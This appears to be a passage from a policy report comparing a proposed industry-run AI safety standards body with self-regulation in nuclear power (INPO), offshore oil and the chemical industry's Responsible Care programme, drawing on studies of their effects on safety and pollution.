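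The Authority's members could create penalties by contract, but FINRA's are harder to escape because they are backed by law. A broker cannot resign from FINRA and keep trading with the public, whereas an AI developer could leave the Authority and still release its model.

The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Li reports that the first round will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Amazon and Microsoft, the Forum's other members, are also not among the three founders.

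A pact among so few firms may not leave its members better off. Suppose only three firms in the five-developer example join and test. Each spends 3 and avoids 3 in losses, 1 from each test, so it breaks even. The two outsiders avoid the same losses and spend nothing. If a fourth firm joined, each member would avoid 4 in losses and come out 1 ahead. The numbers are invented, but the founders of a small pact face the same problem in any industry where outsiders share the benefit, so they have a reason to want the law to bring the others in.

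The working group was also still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. According to Li, some people in the group think CAISI lacks the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models require, and want the Authority to supplement its work with more tests and evaluations. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

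An Authority with its own laboratory could put every member's model through the same test under the same conditions, and its staff would learn from each model what to look for in the next. It could also spread the cost of specialists whom a single auditor could not afford. But a body that writes the standard, runs the test and accredits the people who might find fault with the test has nobody to correct it. CAISI could correct it if CAISI kept the power and the money to repeat a sample of the Authority's tests. If the government instead treated the Authority as a reason to weaken CAISI, the country would lose its one public check on the results.

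### Why the plan has no government in it

The founders first wanted a body under federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order to create one, but the draft stalled. Li attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. These explanations are compatible, since the two men's opposition may have weakened support within the administration.

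Both men had commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, and slower development would probably mean fewer orders. Meta competes with all three founders, though its position was not uniform, since its chief scientist had signed the July petition. Huang also argued on the merits, telling a conference on 14 September that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science". President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

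According to Li, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government intervened further. Congress offered no quicker route to standards. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

The three firms began by asking for federal oversight, which weakens the common suspicion that they invented the Authority to keep regulators away. They might still oppose some kinds of oversight, and the Authority may shape later law. If it spends a year writing standards, legislators short of time and technical staff may well copy them.

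### Too weak, or too strong?

Some critics of the plan think an industry body will be too lenient with its founders, while others think it will be too strict with everyone else.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the other critics of industry self-policing that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, had made the fullest case against it in the summer. ARI accepted that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argued that firms that might gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It said standards had to be mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government, and cited as evidence developers that had retreated from safety commitments over the previous year.

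Others fear the founders' power over their competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had made much the same criticism of Amodei's essay, which he read as a case for stopping open models and concentrating power in Anthropic.

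According to Li, some in the industry fear that open-weight developers will find it hard to take part in the Authority. Its rules could also be harder for them to follow. A firm that runs its model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, block a dangerous account, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be unsafe. A developer whose model anyone may download can do none of these things after release. If the Authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a frontier model within a day, the founders could comply with a few changes to their systems, but no open-weight developer could comply. The rule might still be a good one, because a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a hazard, but the people who write it should include someone it would put at a disadvantage.

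The two complaints are compatible. Standards can be strict about things the founders already do, which burdens only their rivals, and vague about things that would delay the founders' own launches. A rule that forced one of the three founders to postpone a release it wanted would be a good sign that the Authority had avoided this problem. If the founders could comply with every rule without changing anything, that would suggest the opposite, though firms that care about safety may already be doing much of what a sensible rule requires.

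In Li's summary, someone who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public worry. This objection has some force, since the Forum still has no power over its members after three years.

The founders' best argument is that an industry body could act faster than Congress. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while AI can change beyond recognition in the same period. An industry body needs only its members' consent, so it could be running tests before a bill gets through committee. The founders can also argue that they have the engineers and the computers, and that somebody has to work out what a good test is before a legislature can require one. These arguments don't answer ARI's objection to firms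 writing the rules that bind them, but they make a reasonable case for letting the firms write the first draft, provided that somebody else can reject it.

Amodei did not think an industry body was enough. In his June essay, he called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, repeated the demand for such a law on the day of his September essay.

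### December 2026: no launch, and a busier government

By early December 2026 the three firms had not announced a launch, a leader or any members. The publicly known candidates for chief executive and chair come from the September report. The working group had discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Some people on the list had not yet been formally approached.

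The two candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject as well as anyone, but both have potential conflicts of interest. Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator for Anthropic's embedded team, so Barnes would be advising a body that might have to accredit her own organisation. Christiano would have ties to one of the Authority's founders and to the public agency whose work the Authority might duplicate. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could manage this, but excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people who can do the job.

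The Authority had made no progress when Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September, five days after The Information's report (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and so much looser than the Authority is meant to be. In remarks that day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump also ordered that "super intelligence" replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*), hence the name of the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which the White House unveiled in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats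 prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first week of December the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That deadline overtakes part of the Authority's plan. Unless the Authority opens within weeks, developers will choose their auditors before anyone has accredited them, and each firm can negotiate its own terms on what its auditor may see and publish. If the Authority opened later, it would have to accept those contracts or ask its members to reopen them.

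Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by the same week. According to Hashim and colleagues, under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues rank it with the MONITOR Act as the strongest and most comprehensive AI legislation so far.
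- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing system, so that a developer would need approval before it released an advanced model. In effect this would put the Trump administration's existing approach into law.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive of the three.

All three would provide a penalty that a developer cannot avoid by resigning, which the Authority lacks. They would also bind Meta, SpaceXAI and any other firm whose models met the legal definition, whether or not it had joined the Authority.

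The founders' response to such bills is better evidence of their intentions than their support for a body of their own design, and Anthropic's record is mixed. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to pace the frontier. On its face, this law would be much more demanding than a standards body without government oversight.

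The Authority could still have a role if a law passes. In his June essay, Amodei allowed for two kinds of evaluator, a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The Authority could become one of those private organisations, or it could write the technical standards that the new regulator adopts. The founders would then have the federal oversight they first asked for, and critics such as ARI would have a public official who could overrule the founders. If the bills stall, as the summer's bills did, the Authority will need its own way to keep a member that wants to leave.

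## Nuclear power: peer inspection by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private non-profit that inspects and grades America's commercial nuclear plants. Utilities stay in INPO partly because membership is tied to their insurance. No utility had ever left by 2011, when the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO cannot legally fine a member or close a plant, but it is an alliance because it sets common standards, sends inspectors and can make a bad result expensive.

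### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released some radiation and led to billions of dollars in plant losses, clean-up and lawsuits. President Carter's commission on the accident called for strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and by the end of 1980 every US utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined.

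*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes an industry in which each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident at Three Mile Island. Afterwards, the utilities saw that a careless operator anywhere could ruin them all, because the public and the regulator would blame nuclear power in general. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an early example of how they acted on this. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and the case began to expose poor practices at both companies, other plant owners pressed them to settle before more came out. The shared interest that led utilities to inspect each other also gave them a reason to keep bad news from the public.

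The utilities had depended on each other before 1979 too. Trout points out that since 1975 federal law had required every operator to help pay for a very large accident at any plant. Yet they didn't set up an inspecting body or a mutual insurer until after the 1979 accident. The obligation was easy to ignore because they would owe the money only if a disaster happened.

INPO also needed time to gain authority. According to slides from a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, over 30 times what the Frontier Model Forum took in for 2025. Each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns, and INPO matches industry salaries so that it can employ inspectors who know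 as much as the people they inspect.

### From the visit to the insurance premium

The National Commission described INPO's inspections as they worked in 2011, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The peers took what they learned back to their own plants.

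Each inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent, two weeks on site, where it watched operators at work and in a simulated control room, and a week writing the report. Sometimes it spent another week reviewing the report with INPO's president. The inspectors looked at maintenance, engineering, training and how managers behaved. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would teach plants to tick boxes.

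INPO's field notes from a 1985 inspection of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, show what a written finding looks like. The notes begin with an objective, that managers should monitor the plant's work to improve it. The inspector found that managers and supervisors did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching, and linked this to a similar finding from the year before. The inspector recommended that they watch operations and maintenance more often and make sure staff fix the problems they identify. A plant must answer such findings with a written plan, and INPO follows up more closely at weak plants.

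INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president disclosed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, whose company owned a nuclear plant in Michigan, said he always knew more about that plant than about his coal plants (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

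The grades are never made public, but the industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sees them and charges sites with top grades less. NEIL is a mutual owned by its policyholders and covers losses at the plant itself, such as property damage and decontamination. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the utility's cover. Few utilities would give up the insurance on a nuclear plant to avoid an inspection, so the benefits of membership keep them from quitting, as in the five-developer example.

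INPO also meets four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. It keeps the grades confidential at these meetings but tells the agency if it has found serious problems at a particular plant.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

INPO's methods failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, which Philadelphia Electric operated. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the history in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

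INPO noticed the decline early. In December 1984 its inspectors found falling performance and weak supervision, and they told the chief executive. A year later they returned ahead of schedule and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", sent a small team to check progress in April 1986 and met him privately that month. In the autumn the grade rose only to a 4. The NRC had also criticised the plant's management in June, and its chairman met the chief executive in November.

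A tip from insiders finally led to a shutdown. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. When the engineers' complaints to management achieved nothing, they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) says the NRC confirmed reports of sleeping operators and an unattended control room and ordered the plant shut on 31 March 1987. The National Commission later wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the order, but Pate's letter credits the engineers. The letter is better evidence because Pate had good reason to claim the credit himself.

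By then the plant had run for almost 15 months since INPO gave it a 5, the lowest grade. The National Commission described a 5 as triggering a shutdown, but this one did not. The link to insurance hadn't forced a change either, although the company had told INPO in 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation report. INPO's inspections also failed to uncover how badly the operators were behaving. Operators are unlikely to sleep on duty in front of 20 visitors, so a body that relies on scheduled visits also needs a way for insiders to report problems to it.

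INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO criticised the company for blaming the operators and sparing head office. The NRC rejected the same excuse in September 1987. Its chairman told the company that the plant would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That month INPO inspected again and gave the plant another 5. In December the company at first refused to let INPO read its internal interviews about the sleeping, then agreed. One witness said everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

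In his letter of January 1988, Pate blamed senior management and called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He openly asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, so Austin himself had to send the NRC the case against his management. Trout nevertheless describes this as INPO leaking damaging information to the regulator. According to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, Austin sent the letter on 29 January and resigned on 3 February. Several other executives also lost their jobs.

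NRC staff later wrote that the company had responded fully only after "considerable prodding" from the agency and other outside organisations. In August 1988 the NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and smaller fines for 33 operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported. One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December 1989.

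INPO's criticisms were much the same before and after the plant shut down in March 1987, but management could ignore them until it needed outsiders' approval to restart. An inspecting body for AI would probably face the same difficulty with a developer whose chief executive didn't mind a bad grade.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Claims Journal reported that they ran about 60% of the time a year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. This share, the capacity factor, is a better measure of output than of safety. A plant can raise it just by refuelling less often, and after the accident many operators lengthened the time between refuellings from 12 to 18 months.

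Unplanned shutdowns come closer to measuring safety. Most begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction, which strains equipment and can turn a small fault into a larger one. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants, all opened before 1976. Its counts work out roughly as follows.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
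|---|---|---|---|
| Average run before an outage of any kind | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Unplanned outages per plant per year | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Outages from operator error per year, all 47 plants | 49 | 25 | 10 |

The raw counts overstate the early progress, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident and a reactor that is off can't shut down unexpectedly. The risk also depends on how recently the plant restarted and had major repairs. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of an unplanned outage *t* days into a run as

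*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*α* + *βx*).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the pattern of risk that all plants share over a run, and *x* covers the time since refuelling, the length of the last outage and whether the plant was new. *α* is a separate estimate for each plant in each period. Comparing a plant's *α* before and after the accident shows how its risk changed with these other factors held equal.

On this measure, most of the improvement came after 1985 and was concentrated in the plants with the worst records. Most plants that started with low or moderate risk did not improve significantly. This pattern fits INPO's method, which puts the most pressure on the executives of the worst plants. It also fits the NRC's, since the agency stepped up its monitoring and kept several badly run plants shut for years in the late 1980s. Some of the worst plants may also have had bad luck in the late 1970s, in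 which case they would have improved anyway.

The study cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Every utility belonged to INPO and the NRC regulated every plant, so there were no plants outside INPO to compare with. Training also improved (the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988), but INPO and the NRC were both pushing for that.

From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and the mergers that came with it to a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. The effect on safety is less certain. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, and found that safety improved after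 the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and the effect was insignificant in data from before 2008. INPO inspected both groups of reactors, so these comparisons measure the effect of ownership, not the effect of INPO.

INPO very probably helped, but nobody knows by how much. INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities' teams "the bulk of the credit". The National Commission thought INPO appeared to have improved safety, but noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists had faulted some inspections as too lenient and asked whether a body the industry pays can be impartial.

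### A looser version for the whole world

Nuclear operators also have an international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It has about 130 members with 460 plants. Like INPO, it sends teams of peers to review plants and spreads lessons from accidents and near misses.

WANO's members depend on each other just as American utilities do. Trout notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened anti-nuclear movements in distant countries such as Germany and Switzerland. But WANO's members work under dozens of governments, so no single regulator can shut a plant that ignores a review, and no single insurer can raise its premium. WANO is therefore much closer to an advisory federation, though its advice is very thorough. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member when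 the plant's reactors melted down in 2011, though one accident doesn't prove the reviews useless. A body for AI that included both American and Chinese developers would also lack a single regulator or insurer that could make a member act.

### What the oil industry copied

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a spill of more than four million barrels of oil. The National Commission that President Obama set up to investigate recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modeled on INPO. The companies' chief executives would lead the institute, which would audit members, compare their safety records every year, and use rewards and sanctions. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. After five years an outside reviewer would judge the results, and if they were good, the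 government could make membership a condition of drilling.

The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby. API wrote many of the industry's technical standards but had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every offshore company to have a full safety management system. A lobby has to defend even its weakest members publicly, so it is badly placed to discipline them. INPO's chief executive told the commission that INPO could not act as an advocate for nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

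API created the Center for Offshore Safety and kept it in-house. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that API also denied the whole industry was at fault, arguing that a single incident should not cast doubt on everyone else. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities had concluded that one company's accident did cast doubt on them all, and INPO depended on that shared view.

In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* urged the industry to finally follow the commission's advice, and suggested making the Center independent of API. The study also proposed requiring every organisation working offshore to join, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. Six years after the spill, the industry's safety centre had copied INPO's purpose but was neither independent nor compulsory, so it lacked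 much of what gave INPO its influence.

Some of the obstacles were real. The industry had many more kinds of firms and equipment than nuclear power did, and the commission expected companies to worry, as AI developers do, about antitrust claims and about inspectors seeing trade secrets.

### Would peer inspection work for AI developers?

The paper *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI in terms of catastrophic risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks the Frontier Model Forum may be the beginning of a body like INPO but has "a very long way to go".

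Trout argues that developers need to watch each other because of free riding and the unilateralist's curse. The curse would remain even if every developer cared only about the public. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Peer inspection could lower that chance, because someone else would examine a firm's judgment before the firm acted on it.

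INPO had several advantages that AI developers mostly lack. One was that its members did not compete for customers. As Davis and Wolfram explain, regulated utilities ran the industry for its first four decades, and most owned only one or two reactors. A utility in Ohio lost nothing when its engineers helped a plant in Georgia. AI developers sell to the same customers, so a Google engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn information very valuable to Google. Outside specialists could inspect developers instead, but the developers would then lose the exchange of knowledge that makes INPO's visits useful to the plants.

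Competition may be less of an obstacle to keeping a body like INPO than to starting one. INPO survived the sale of almost half of US reactors into competitive markets, and neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai found that the sales made reactors less safe. But INPO was about 20 years old by then. Electricity is also the same product whoever makes it, whereas a slightly better AI model can take a rival's customers within weeks.

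The utilities also feared their regulator, which could revoke a plant's licence. The National Commission describes how electric utilities policed themselves without a regulator in handling coal ash, the toxic waste from coal plants. Political opposition had blocked regulation, and the utilities relied on a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. AI developers would have a similar regulator to fear if Congress passed one of the three frontier AI bills.

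Shared insurance would be the hardest of INPO's advantages to reproduce without a law. Trout doubts that AI developers will form a mutual insurer on their own, partly because overconfident founders buy too little cover. He proposes that the government require them to insure against catastrophes, under rules that encourage a single specialised mutual and prevent self-insurance. The mutual could then inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Trout's employer might benefit from such a rule, but it did not fund the paper. NEIL is a good but imperfect precedent. It covers the utility's own plant, which the utility badly wants to protect, whereas most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion.

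Finally, nuclear plants are easy to compare because they stay in one place, use a few known designs and change slowly. An inspector from one plant can therefore recognise good practice at another. A developer may release several models in the two years between INPO's visits, and nobody has decades of experience running any of them. This matters most if inspectors grade the models. But many of INPO's findings at Peach Bottom concerned supervision, training and managers who ignored warnings, and inspectors could look for the same failings at an AI developer. They could check who may give an AI agent internet access, who receives the alarm if it leaves its test environment, and whether anyone responded the last time the alarm went off.

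## Chemicals: Responsible Care before and after outside audits

American chemical makers faced much the same problem as the nuclear utilities, but for more than a decade they tried to solve it without compulsory inspections. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

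The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental rules that every member had to adopt. The ACC had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

### Rules without checks

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, emergency planning with neighbours, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They set out what firms had to organise but did not require particular results. The pollution code, for example, required an ongoing reduction in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less office paper.

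Early Responsible Care was a federation, but its rules were like those of an alliance. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash (2002) explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the codes at first had no deadline, and that only a consultant hired by the ACC saw how individual firms were doing. The ACC's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had removed none. One of its directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

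Most of the Responsible Care facilities surveyed in two studies in the 1990s did not share all the information that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 telephone survey in which the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, asked 192 facilities nine questions about their safety and environmental policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

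### Who belonged, and who cleaned up

King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions whether or not their owners belonged to it. They used reports covering 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants.

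Adding up pounds of emissions would treat arsenic and rubbing alcohol as equally harmful. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by the size of the spill that a plant must report to the authorities. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of size *s* would normally emit, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

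*E*\* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*².

A plant is dirtier than similar plants if its weighted emissions *E* exceed *E*\*. A firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

In 1990 the members of Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. They also worked in more polluting branches of the industry, and their plants emitted more than other plants of the same size and type.

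Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but in a simple comparison members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, though this stricter method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' progress, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed that progress. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. One explanation they offer is that Responsible Care turned critics' attention to the firms outside it.

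### How a weak programme attracts the wrong members

King and Lenox attributed the poor results partly to adverse selection, because membership gave polluters some protection. A firm that was sued could cite the codes as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

Suppose that lawsuits, protests and inspections cost a clean firm $2 million a year and a dirty one $6 million. The dirty firm could become clean for $5 million a year, but it would save only $4 million, so it stays dirty. A programme then offers both firms a badge for $1 million a year in fees and paperwork, without checking their conduct. Outsiders trust the badge a little, which cuts a member's costs from lawsuits, protests and inspections by a quarter. Only the dirty firm joins, because the badge would save it $1.5 million a year but save the clean firm only $0.5 million.

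Now suppose that inspectors admit only clean firms, and that outsiders trust the badge enough to cut a member's costs by three quarters. The clean firm joins because it saves 1.5 and membership costs only 1. The dirty firm would save 5.5, as its costs would drop from 6 to 0.5, but it stays out because it would have to pay 6 first, 5 to clean up and 1 for membership.

This is a good account of what can go wrong, but the chemical data support it less well than its fame suggests. Responsible Care was a new condition of membership in an old trade association. Most of the dirty members in 1990 had presumably joined for lobbying and other services, before the programme could improve their reputation. King and Lenox also found little evidence that firms joining between 1991 and 1996 differed from existing members, or that clean firms were leaving. The figures show that the programme had a disproportionate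 number of polluters and failed to speed up their progress, but not that polluters rushed to join it.

### Did membership make pollution worse?

Comparisons between members and non-members have a basic weakness because firms choose whether to belong. If the firms that find it hardest to cut pollution are also the keenest to look green, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme helps them.

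Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for what economists call instruments, which here are influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper or more attractive for the whole company, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change what the Louisiana plant emits. They also used membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and the share of members in each branch of the industry.

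They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana. Statistical tests showed no sign of this, but they can't rule it out. The estimate also depends on the data and the design. The earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, measured air pollution per employee and estimated the average effect at between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. The 15.9% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that self-reported membership brought no general reduction, which appears in both versions and in King and Lenox's work.

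### The distributors who expelled members

Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and deliver to customers, set up a similar programme in 1991 through the National Association of Chemical Distributors. By 2000 the distributors' programme was much stricter than Responsible Care, as Nash's account of the two shows.

| | Manufacturers | Distributors |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Optional, and about half had undergone one | Compulsory, every three years |
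| Who carried it out | A consultant leading a team of industry managers and outsiders | An independent auditing firm |
| What happened to laggards | The association urged them to do more, and some reportedly resigned | The association expelled 3 firms in 1995 for refusing a review of their policies by mail, and later 9 for refusing a site visit |
| Who saw the report | Whoever the firm chose | Usually not the public |

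The distributors' association was able to expel firms because its members had a commercial reason to stay. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a manufacturer could stop dealing with a distributor that failed. Distributors were tired of a different inspection from every supplier and preferred a single audit that all suppliers would accept. Eighteen manufacturers also paid for visits to check what distributors actually did, such as how they unloaded hazardous chemicals from their trucks, rather than whether they had written procedures.

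The threat of expulsion changed who stayed, since 12 firms gave up their membership rather than submit to a review. It probably also deterred firms with something to hide from applying, but Nash had no pollution figures for distributors inside and outside the programme that could confirm this. Her evidence suggests that a body's power to punish may come from trading relationships, because manufacturers were reluctant to discipline each other but willing to discipline the firms they traded with. A hospital or bank could put similar pressure on an AI developer by refusing to buy an unaudited model.

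### The auditors arrive

In 2002 the ACC announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. By then the codes no longer set members apart. Laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited firms visit a member's headquarters and some of its plants, and the member must renew its certificate every three years.

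The auditors check that a firm has a system for setting environmental and safety goals, measuring progress and correcting failures, but they don't require any particular level of emissions. In the example of the clean and dirty firms, such an audit could backfire. If outsiders trusted the certificate as proof of cleanliness, a dirty firm with good paperwork would save 4.5 a year without cleaning up.

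To find out what certification achieved, economists compared how member and non-member plants changed after 2005:

effect = (change at member plants) − (change at non-member plants).

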